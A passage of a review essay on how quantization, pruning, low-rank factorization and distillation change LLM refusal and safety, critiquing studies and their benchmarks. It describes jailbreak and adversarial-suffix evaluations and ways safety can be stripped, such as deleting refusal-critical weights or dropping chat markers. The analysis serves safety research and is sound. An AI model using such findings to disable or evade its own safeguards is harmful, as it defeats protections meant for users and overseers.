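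A second experiment compared checkpoints from the same training run. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's replies gave a lower loss than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's replies. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But the two losses are measured on different texts, and the earlier checkpoint's replies may be easier to predict.

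Fast reversal doesn't require a pull toward pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive it from the way ordinary training updates probabilities. In the simplest case, the part of the update that comes from the model's own state is

$$F = -p\,C_{+} + (1-p)\,C_{-},$$

where $p$ is the probability of an aligned reply, and $C_{+}$ and $C_{-}$ measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few aligned or unaligned options. If both are 0.5, a model that is aligned 90% of the time gets a push of −0.4, and one that is aligned 10% of the time gets +0.4. The push is away from whichever extreme the model has reached, not toward its pretraining. Huang and colleagues also found that models relearned alignment faster after losing it than they had learned it the first time. They had not simply gone back to their pretrained state.

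Neither theory applies directly to rounding, because both describe what happens when a model is trained further on new data. Rounding adds no data and isn't guided by a loss, so the theories give no reason for its errors to favor what the model learned from the larger dataset. The elasticity theorem also treats all the data as one pool, so it predicts that behaviors learned from little data are fragile, whether they were learned early or late. The effect of model size differs too, since larger models reverted faster in Ji and colleagues' experiments, but quantization changed fewer decisions in larger reward models.

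### Do quantized models move toward their base models?

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, describe quantized models as reverting to their unaligned state. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | SafetyBench (%) | General accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
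| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 50.3 | 67.2 | 6.14 |
| Aligned | 62.6 | 68.0 | 7.23 |
| Aligned, round-to-nearest | 37.5 | 34.9 | 118.39 |
| Aligned, OSTQuant | 57.5 | 65.3 | 8.29 |

The model quantized with round-to-nearest scored far below the pretrained model on everything, so it had broken down rather than reverted to pretrained behavior. OSTQuant, a stronger quantization method, left the safety score between those of the pretrained and aligned models, which could be partial reversion. But reversion should also have lowered perplexity toward the pretrained model's 6.14, and it rose to 8.29. These results therefore don't show reversion, though general damage could be hiding some.

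Yu and colleagues found that quantization moved a trained model back toward the starting model. They trained DeepSeek-V3 to write in a distinctive conversational style and then quantized it to FP8, an 8-bit format. Training raised the style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2, and quantization lowered it to 1.081, removing about 42% of the gain. General ability didn't fall (1.438 before quantization, 1.491 after).

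This is a special case, though, because DeepSeek had released the original weights in FP8, so they already lay on a grid, as in the example with 5.0 and 5.3. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) notes that a stored weight in such a model doesn't change until its update reaches half a grid step. With the numbers used earlier, half a step is 0.01, or 50 times the size of the update, so the signal from a million weights would be zero instead of 200. Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the scale that minimized the rounding error, which is normally good practice. The style score fell as low as 0.260, as expected if the search was finding the original grid. The late-training argument therefore does apply when someone fine-tunes a model released in a low-precision format and then converts it back.

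In tests of ability rather than refusal, other models show no general tendency for later training to be more fragile. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) measured how much 3-bit quantization hurt SmolLM3 after each stage of its training. The damage grew after one intermediate stage and shrank after another, which taught the model to handle longer texts. In *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025), 3-bit versions of an instruction-tuned model lost about 5% on math and code tasks, while 3-bit versions of its base model lost up to 10%.

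In Kaya's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks after 4-bit quantization. For refusal, this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that rounding undoes late training, because a model moving back toward pretraining should refuse less.

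## Pruning and low-rank factorization

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly. Pruning deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged, which usually causes a larger error. In the earlier example with six weights (0.70, −0.32, 0.11, 0.04, −0.58 and 0.23), 4-bit rounding moved the weights a Euclidean distance of 0.058. Deleting the three weights closest to zero moves them 0.258, more than four times as far, and saves less space. In a large matrix whose weights follow a bell curve, deleting the half closest to zero removes about 7% of the weights' total squared size, while 4-bit rounding causes a squared error of roughly 1%.

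Deletion also always moves a weight toward zero, whereas rounding raises some weights and lowers others. If all six inputs equal 1, the output is 0.18 with the original weights, 0.10 with the rounded weights and −0.20 with the pruned weights. The three deleted weights were all positive, so the errors from deleting them did not cancel.

Pruning half of a matrix's weights can still preserve most of what alignment training added. If training raised every weight in a matrix of normally distributed weights by the same tiny amount, magnitude pruning at 50% would keep about 93% of the total increase, because the few weights that cross the cutoff change by far more than training moved them. As with rounding, the main danger to a late-learned behavior is the noise that pruning adds to the weights.

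A third difference is that pruning removes weights according to a score, which often depends on calibration data. If a weight's input is large only when a request is harmful, Wanda could remove the weight when calibrated on ordinary web text but keep it when calibrated on refusals.

*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of calibration text. Text with higher perplexity tended to preserve general ability better, but math and coding ability worse. Earlier studies averaged over general benchmarks, so they found that the choice of text hardly mattered. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that calibrating on generic text can give badly wrong estimates of which weights matter, and that pruning hurts reasoning models more than others.

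### An early gain in refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported that light pruning made some chat models harder to jailbreak. They used Wanda to delete 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights in LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2, which have about 7 billion weights each. In LLaMA-2, this removed about 3% to 10% of all weights. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays, making 2,250 requests.

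Of the three models, LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral, LLaMA-2 was the safest before pruning and improved the most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm, with a peak at 20% sparsity. At 30% sparsity, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. Pruning only the attention layers helped LLaMA-2 more than pruning only the MLP layers or pruning all layers.

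The pruned model may have become safer, or it may have become less able to follow a disguised request. The scoring rules out the crudest kind of inability. Hasan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to sort replies into refusals, failed attempts and successful answers, and they counted failed attempts as successful jailbreaks. A model that tried to help and wrote nonsense would therefore have looked less safe. General ability also fell only slightly at 20%, as these results for LLaMA-2 show:

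| Attention weights deleted | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Perplexity | Refusals of 5,720 AdvBench jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.3 | 19.7 | 6.94 | 5,699 |
| 10% | 48.1 | 17.8 | 7.02 | 5,704 |
| 20% | 47.5 | 18.2 | 7.16 | 5,706 |
| 30% | 47.0 | 15.5 | 7.26 | 5,695 |

A general loss of ability does not seem to have caused the extra refusals, because they decreased at 30% rather than continuing to increase, even though the math score dropped by a fifth at that level.

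Pruning may still have impaired the model in a subtler way, by making it lose track of the role-play. Hasan and colleagues measured how much of the attention from the words of the harmful task went to other words of the task rather than to the jailbreak text around it. That share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. The pruned model also predicted the jailbreak prompts worse than the original did, even for tasks that both models predicted equally well. Hasan and colleagues think that pruning acts as a regularizer, removing overfitted detail and helping the model generalize to strange prompts. But a model that had become worse at following elaborate role-plays would produce the same measurements.

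In the published example, the pruned model still begins its reply with the name of the character it was told to play and then refuses, so it has not lost the role entirely. A better test would put harmless tasks into the same ten prompts. If the pruned model refused those more often too, or dropped the role, its extra refusals would be due more to poor instruction-following than to better judgment.

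The gain is not remarkably large either. In Kaya's experiments, one random shuffle of the rounding errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 7.3 points. At 20% sparsity, Wanda deletes most of the weights it deletes at 10%, and others, so the damage at the three sparsity levels is closer to one pattern than to three independent ones.

The results on other attacks are weak. On AdvBench jailbreaks, the best pruned model refused only seven more of the 5,720 requests than the original model did. Hasan and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a request, on ten requests. It succeeded on four with the original model, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. They give a p-value of 0.03 for the drop at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives 0.09. Hand-written jailbreaks also worked better at 30% sparsity than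 before pruning.

### When inability looks like safety

Heavier pruning makes this problem much worse. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that a model attempts and $c$ the share of attempts that produce a usable answer. If only usable answers count as harm, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = a \cdot c.$$

Suppose pruning raises the share of harmful requests a model attempts ($a$) from 40% to 50%, but lowers the share of those attempts that succeed ($c$) from 90% to 50%. The attack success rate falls from 36% to 25%, even though the model refuses less often. If someone later restored its abilities with a little extra training, they could end up with a capable model that attempts half of all harmful requests.

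In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned LLaMA-2 and Tülu-2 models with four methods, removing between 10% and 60% of the weights, and scored the models' text with automatic classifiers. Heavy magnitude pruning of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 brought its toxicity and disrespect scores close to zero, but only because its output was no longer language. On question-answering tests of stereotypes, bias mostly stayed the same or grew.

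A model that has lost ability can also make errors in both directions, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested a method that chooses which parts of a model to skip for each prompt. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 35.3% of the requests it should have refused, and its overall accuracy at deciding whether to refuse was only 57.5%. Since its total error rate was 42.5%, it must have wrongly refused an even larger share of the harmless requests. The model had become bad at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just more willing to help with harm. Protecting the parts that matter for refusal cut the rate of missed refusals to 21.6% and raised accuracy to 74.1%.

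### The first broad comparison

Hong and colleagues compared pruning with quantization on three models with 13 billion weights: LLaMA-2, its chat version and Vicuna. They used two quantization methods (GPTQ and AWQ) and three pruning methods (magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda). They tested the models on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores models from 0 to 100 on each of eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness.

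Quantizing to 8 bits lowered no score by 3 points or more, and even at 4 bits, LLaMA-2 Chat lost less than 5 points on every dimension. Deleting half the weights in the 2:4 pattern produces a model about the same size as the 8-bit one, but it lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three dimensions. Hong and colleagues concluded that quantization is the more reliable way to shrink a model without changing its behavior.

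Pruning has also done worse than quantization in later work. Xu, Gupta and colleagues found that pruned models began to differ clearly from the originals at about 40% sparsity, while quantized models mostly kept their levels of bias and toxicity. Pruning also reduces abilities, as von Rad and colleagues' math scores showed. But Hong and colleagues used only the 2:4 pattern, which does more damage than allowing zeros in any position, so their results overstate the harm of pruning in general.

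The claim that 4-bit quantization is faithful has held up less well. None of the eight dimensions directly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the later audits by Kadadekar and Kaya found 4-bit builds in which refusal shifted by 10 points or more. Also, when Hong and colleagues made the 4-bit GPTQ build with three different samples of calibration text, its scores on fairness, ethics and one kind of robustness varied by more than 5 points, which is as large as the margin they use to call a build faithful.

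Their 3-bit results show that a loss of ability can make a model look less safe as well as safer. The 3-bit GPTQ build of LLaMA-2 Chat lost about 50 points on toxicity. It responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for the higher-precision versions, and did not follow an instruction to avoid toxic content. Its score on a general instruction-following test fell from 7.00 to 2.89 out of 10, while the 3-bit AWQ build still scored 6.42 and did not have the same drop on toxicity. Safety here depended on following an instruction, so the model became less safe when it lost that ability. The same loss could make it look safer in a jailbreak, where the instruction is part of the attack.

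### Do pruning scores hit the weights behind refusal?

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. In the Llama-2 chat models, these made up about 3% of the weights. Deleting them raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

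The drop from 58% to 50% is larger than it sounds, because random guessing would score about 37.5% on those six tasks. The model lost about two fifths of its accuracy above that level. Wei and colleagues also deleted the weights that mattered most for refusal without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, and accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Refusal therefore depends heavily on general language ability, and the 3% are only the part that researchers could separate from it.

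Wanda, when calibrated on ordinary text, is unlikely to give this separable part special protection, because those weights are not among the most important for ordinary tasks. But Wanda at 50% deletes only the lower-scoring half of the weights, and a weight outside the top few percent can still be in the upper half. A direct answer would require counting how many of the critical weights Wanda deletes.

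Chhabra and Khalili (2025) provide an indirect test in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used the pruning method Wanda to delete half the weights of two Llama chat models, calibrating it either on refusals of harmful requests or on general instructions with the safety-related ones filtered out. The table shows attack success on 100 AdvBench requests, sent either directly or with an adversarial suffix. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each pruned model's refusal direction and the original model's.

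| Model | Build | Direct (%) | With suffix (%) | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 16 | 9 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general instructions | 17 | 24 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude | 60 | 35 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1 | 1 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general instructions | 4 | 13 | 0.90 |

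With general calibration, Wanda removed half of each model's weights and barely changed its response to direct requests, so it must have spared much of what refusal needs. Adversarial suffixes worked more often in both models, however, so pruning did remove something that helps against attacks. Calibrating on refusals prevented more than half of that increase. The two kinds of calibration differ by only about ten percentage points, and the refusals used for calibration came from the same benchmark as the test requests, so the protection may not extend to other kinds of harm. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) reports a similar result for truthfulness. A method calibrated partly on truthfulness questions preserved the model's internal signals of true and false statements better than Wanda did.

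Magnitude pruning looks far worse, but this may be partly due to the scoring. Chhabra and Khalili counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would count as harmful, though a toxicity classifier would count it as safe.

Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruning is less safe than quantization because it rotates the refusal direction, which quantization leaves almost unchanged. Their results fit this explanation poorly. In both models, the Wanda build whose refusal direction was less similar to the original's was the safer one. Chhabra and Khalili also picked the most effective refusal direction separately for each build, and in most pruned builds it came from a different layer or token position than in the original. Directions from different layers or positions can differ even if pruning rotates neither. In the only pruned build where both the layer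 and token position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90.

#### Newer models

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied the weights behind harmful answers rather than those behind refusal. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and several others. They found that the ability to write harmful answers depends on about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Deleting these weights greatly reduced harmful answers under eight kinds of jailbreak, while deleting random weights of the same size did not.

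These weights are largely separate from those behind refusal, and researchers could damage either ability without destroying the other. When Orgad and colleagues also removed the model's ability to refuse, it often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. This is also an inability, but a narrow one, because the models kept most of their skills and could still explain why a request was harmful. Such a model is safer, at least until someone retrains it, since training on a few harmful examples restored most of the ability to answer harmful requests. However, the pruned models followed ordinary instructions less well and refused harmless requests more often, including questions about personal finance.

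Alignment training seems to create this separation. Across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, harmful answers became easier to remove separately after the model was trained on preferences between better and worse replies. An older Mistral model without explicit safety training did not show this separation.

An ordinary pruning score doesn't measure whether a weight supports refusal or harmful answers. Pruning may delete either kind of weight or both, so refusal could increase or decrease. That might explain why LLaMA-2 refused more at 20% sparsity and less at 30%, though nobody has shown it for that model. The choice of layers may matter too. Wei and colleagues found that the weights for safety and for ordinary tasks overlap more in attention layers than in MLP layers, and Zong and colleagues transferred far more refusal by copying MLP weights than by copying attention weights. Hasan and colleagues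 deleted attention weights, and may therefore have left in place most of the refusal weights that are separable from those for ordinary tasks.

### Low-rank factorization

Low-rank factorization removes whole directions instead of single weights. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) tested how this affects privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness. The study compressed the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 with three methods: plain singular value decomposition (SVD), FWSVD, which accounts for the importance of weights, and BASEL, which chooses directions by their relevance to the task. In the table, "SVD-70" keeps the largest singular values until they add up to 70% of the total.

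| Measure | Original | SVD-70 | SVD-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses leaked from training data (%) | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Personal details leaked from the conversation (%) | 5.7 | 47.3 | 56.6 |
| Accuracy lost when an attacker rewords question pairs (points) | 37.5 | 16.4 | 9.9 |
| Moral judgments, no examples (% correct) | 52.9 | 41.9 | 12.8 |
| Moral judgments, with examples (% correct) | 63.1 | 64.8 | 56.7 |
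| Largest error gap between groups (%) | 0.05 | 4.67 | 2.78 |

Compression seems to have improved privacy in one sense and worsened it in another, while robustness rose and ethics and fairness fell. The compressed models' lack of ability could explain much of this pattern.

The drop in leaked training data is the most believable gain. To reproduce someone's email address, a model needs a detailed memory of its training text, and a lower-rank model can store less detail. Leakage also fell in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.44% to zero. This loss of memorized text benefits the people whose addresses it contained.

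The gain in robustness is doubtful. Asante and colleagues measured robustness as the gap between accuracy on normal text and accuracy on text that an attacker has altered. A model that guesses would have no gap, because it would score 50% on both. Under SVD-50, the gap for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 21.9 to 0.015 points on one task and from 63.4 to 0.02 on another. Under even stronger compression, LLaMA-2 scored 3.5 points higher on altered movie reviews than on normal ones. We would expect these results from a model that has largely stopped responding to the text.

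The drop in ethics accuracy has a similar problem. The test asks whether an action is "wrong" or "not wrong", so guessing should get about half the answers right. The original model scored 52.9% without examples, so it showed almost no moral judgment even before compression. Under the strongest compression, accuracy fell to 5.0%. Losing moral judgment alone can't push a two-option score that far below half, so the compressed model was probably failing to give answers in the expected form. With examples that showed the form, it recovered to 53.4%, about the level of guessing.

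The fairness results are also hard to interpret. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups. The original model's gap of 0.05% suggests that it gave almost everyone the same answer. The gap also varied widely between methods. At the 50% setting, it was 0.07% with BASEL and 16.67% with FWSVD.

The clearest harm is the leak of personal details that a user had mentioned earlier in the conversation. Asante and colleagues argue that low-rank factorization damages the directions that produce refusals. If $v$ is the vector that leads to a refusal and $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are a weight matrix's output directions, from the largest singular value to the smallest, then

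$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k u_k, \qquad \text{lost part} = \sum_{k=r'+1}^{r} \lambda_k^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the amount of $v$ along direction $k$ and $r'$ is the number of directions kept. Suppose that there are four directions and that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the squared length of $v$ lies along them. Keeping only the first two loses 70% of it.

The formula is correct, but it applies to any vector, including one that leads to compliance. Compression would weaken refusal more than other behaviors only if refusal lay mainly along directions with small singular values, and the derivation doesn't show that it does. The measurements don't fit the explanation well either. Without examples, the original model refused to reveal personal details only 2.4% of the time. Eliminating every refusal could therefore have raised leaks by at most 2.4 percentage points, but they rose by about 51.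 Most of the original model's replies were neither refusals nor the correct detail, so compression must have changed something besides refusal.

The compressed LLaMA-2 was also the base version, which had no alignment training and therefore little refusal to damage, so the experiments are weak evidence about chat models. Wei and colleagues removed directions from Llama-2 chat models and measured refusal. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to break refusal. But when they removed the directions that mattered least for refusal, one kind of attack succeeded less often. The choice of directions to remove may therefore affect safety more than the number removed.

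Newer work on low-rank methods has not filled the gap in safety evidence. *SigmaScale* (2026) introduced a method whose compressed models degrade sharply under extreme compression, especially Llama 3.1, but it reports only perplexity and standard benchmarks. Capability results are also hard to compare, because some methods combine factorization with other techniques, such as mixed precision. *LowRankArena* (2026) separates these techniques from factorization and fixes the test conditions. Applying the same approach to aligned chat models, and counting refusal, over-refusal and gibberish separately, would show whether low-rank factorization makes them less safe or only less capable.

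## What distilled models inherit from their teachers

Quantization and pruning start with the weights that made the original model refuse, while distillation trains a student on its teacher's output. What the student learns therefore depends on which prompts the teacher answers. The distillation loss compares the two models only at positions in the training text. If that text contains recipes, code and math problems but no harmful requests, the loss doesn't measure whether the student refuses harmful requests as its teacher does. Two teachers that differed only in how they handle such requests would then produce the same training data.

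A July 2026 study by the company CTGT fits this expectation. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to improve GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning about finance. According to the software vendor Penligent, the student got better at finance, but a separate test showed no statistically significant transfer of the teacher's selective way of answering sensitive prompts.

When the training text is silent about refusal, the student's response to a harmful request depends on its starting weights and on side effects of the training. Starting weights differ a great deal between uses of distillation:

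- **Repairing a pruned model**, as Nvidia did with Minitron. The student is a damaged copy of its teacher and still holds some of what made the original refuse. The risk is that training on ordinary text restores ability faster than refusal, so that the repaired model can carry out requests that the damaged one could only bungle.
- **Training a fresh student**, which starts from random weights or from a pretrained model without alignment training. It has few or no refusals of its own and has to learn them from the teacher's data.
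- **Training an aligned student further.** The student already refuses harmful requests before distillation begins, and may or may not still do so afterward.

Most of the published experiments use students that were already aligned.

### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three aligned chat models from larger models of the same families: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. The training data was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from the reference answers:

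$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{reference}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Each student trained once with its chat format's special markers and once on plain text. All the main tests used the chat format. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests. The last column shows a control trained only on the reference answers, without a teacher.

| Student | Test | Before (%) | Distilled, plain text (%) | Distilled, chat format (%) | No teacher, chat format (%) |
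| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in the chat format raised the attack success rate of every student on all four benchmarks in the study. The rate more than tripled for Llama on HarmBench and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Rates on direct requests from AdvBench stayed below 6% even after the increase.

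The control suggests that imitation caused only part of this. For Qwen, training on the reference answers without a teacher did as much damage as training with one, and the same is true of Gemma on SORRY-Bench. In those cases, the likely cause is further training on harmless conversations, which a developer might do for many reasons other than compression. The teacher clearly made the damage worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

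Budathoki and colleagues suspect that alignment training associates refusal with the chat markers, and that training on thousands of helpful replies after the same markers weakens this association. This would explain why plain-text training did less harm. However, plain-text students also learned less, scoring about 24 on average for overlap with reference answers, compared with about 29 for students trained in the chat format.

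Plain-text training also seems to shift some of the safety loss to prompts without chat markers, which the standard test doesn't include. When the researchers sent SORRY-Bench requests without the markers, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of them, up from 19.9% before distillation. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the markers.

In another experiment, only the teacher or only the student used the chat format, and attack success rose by at most 2.3 points. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but every large rise in attack success occurred when the two formats matched, including Llama's 17.6-point rise on HarmBench when neither model used the chat markers. A student may learn less from a teacher that reads a differently formatted prompt.

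The study also measured how closely each student's refusal direction matched the original. After chat-format distillation, the cosine similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.75 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen, far lower than in any of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction also shrank, by about half in Gemma. After plain-text distillation, the similarity was at least 0.97 in all three models. But attack success on HarmBench had more than doubled in the Llama student distilled this way, so an intact refusal direction does not guarantee that a distilled model will resist attacks, as was also true of quantized models.

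### Refusals copied from a safer teacher

Adding harmful requests and a safe teacher's refusals to the training data, the obvious remedy, can make students less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three aligned students on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, including some languages absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these test prompts, a lower rate than any student's.

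| Student | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after training on all replies (%) | Unsafe after training on simple refusals only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Llama's increase did not (p ≈ 0.73), although it gave fewer safe replies because more of its answers were irrelevant or unnatural. Three larger students with 12 to 14 billion weights also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. The training also lowered all three main students' GSM8K scores by between 4 and 8 points.

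A judge model classified 57% of the replies from the teacher, o1-mini, as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" replies, which are safe but come close to harmful material, such as careful answers about controversial history or an unsafe role-play. Writing a boundary reply requires a judgment about how much is safe to discuss, but the student is trained only on the finished reply. It may therefore learn to engage with dangerous topics without learning where to stop.

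Removing the boundary replies made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been before distillation and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe rate. This is good evidence that distilled models can learn refusal from text, but weaker evidence that the boundary replies caused the original loss of safety, because removing them also shrank the training set. Training on a random sample of the same size would separate the two effects. The test also contained only harmful prompts, so some of the gain may be over-refusal.

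An aligned student can therefore lose safety whether its training data contains only harmful requests or none at all. In both studies, the students had learned to refuse during their developers' own alignment training, and new training on text from another source disturbed that behavior. *ThinkSafe* (2026) avoids this mismatch by having the student write its own refusals, prompted by an instruction to refuse, instead of copying a larger teacher's.

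### Why one comparison found an improvement

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, that distillation makes small models more trustworthy. They distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, the same model family and sizes as in the template study, using Alpaca, another set of general instructions. Each score below is an average over several tests.

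| Model | Ethics (%) | Privacy (%) | Robustness (%) | Fairness (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, 7B | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| Student before, 3B | 80.1 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 54.9 |
| Student after, 3B | 82.1 | 41.4 | 69.9 | 32.5 | 56.5 |

The two studies differ mainly in what they measured. Budathoki and colleagues counted how often a student carried out harmful requests. Lin and colleagues tested moral judgments, attitudes to private information, resistance to altered text, and stereotypes, but not refusal. A distilled model could do better on all four tests and still carry out more harmful requests.

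The improvement is also hard to credit to the teacher. The student began ahead of its teacher on robustness and fairness, so closer imitation should have lowered those scores, but both rose. Only the gains in ethics and privacy moved toward the teacher. Lin and colleagues did not train a control on the same data without a teacher. When they quantized the same 3-billion-weight model to 4 bits with GPTQ, its overall score rose from 54.9% to 56.0%. Since rounding alone can add 1.1 points, a 1.6-point gain in a single distilled model is weak evidence that the teacher helped.

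### Distilled reasoning models

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are the most widely tested students. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 open models under many kinds of attack and reports that the R1 students were consistently less safe than their base models and among the three most vulnerable families. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original on every safety test, and calls for more alignment training after distillation.

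Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if both the final answer and the reasoning before it were harmless, so a model that reasons at length has more chances to fail than one that answers directly. They also scored each model on the attack that worked best against it. The three safest models in their comparison were all reasoning models, so reasoning does not by itself make a model unsafe.

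Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found more mixed results. They compared all six students with the Instruct (chat) versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and, in a separate test, asked them risky questions and counted the harmful answers.

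| Student | Recognition, Instruct model (%) | Recognition, R1 student (%) | Harmful answers, Instruct model (%) | Harmful answers, R1 student (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama, 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

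Recognition fell in four of the six pairs, but harmful answers also fell in four. The most consistent loss was in recognizing discrimination, where all six students scored 2 to 25 points lower than the Instruct models.

Only one of these pairs compares a model before and after distillation, although Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe them all that way. According to DeepSeek's model cards, only the 70-billion-weight Llama student began as an Instruct model. The other five began as pretrained models without chat training, which makes them fresh students in the sense used above. They never had the Instruct models' alignment training, so a lower score doesn't show that distillation removed anything. In the 70-billion-weight Llama pair, recognition fell by 4.9 points and harmful answers halved, while refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1%.

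The teacher, R1, also had limited safe behavior to pass on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gives harmful answers to many unsafe prompts and notes that it had no extensive safety training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers write that the model relies heavily on a separate risk control system, and they advise anyone who runs open models to add something similar. Training a student on R1's replies doesn't give it the external filter that can block R1's harmful answers.

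Training a student model on reasoning about safety helps, but it doesn't make the student's refusals reliable. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested students distilled this way by sampling eight replies to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe reply when sampled only once got a safe reply more than half the time, which suggests that the students had learned to refuse them but did not do so consistently.

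### What developers say about copied models

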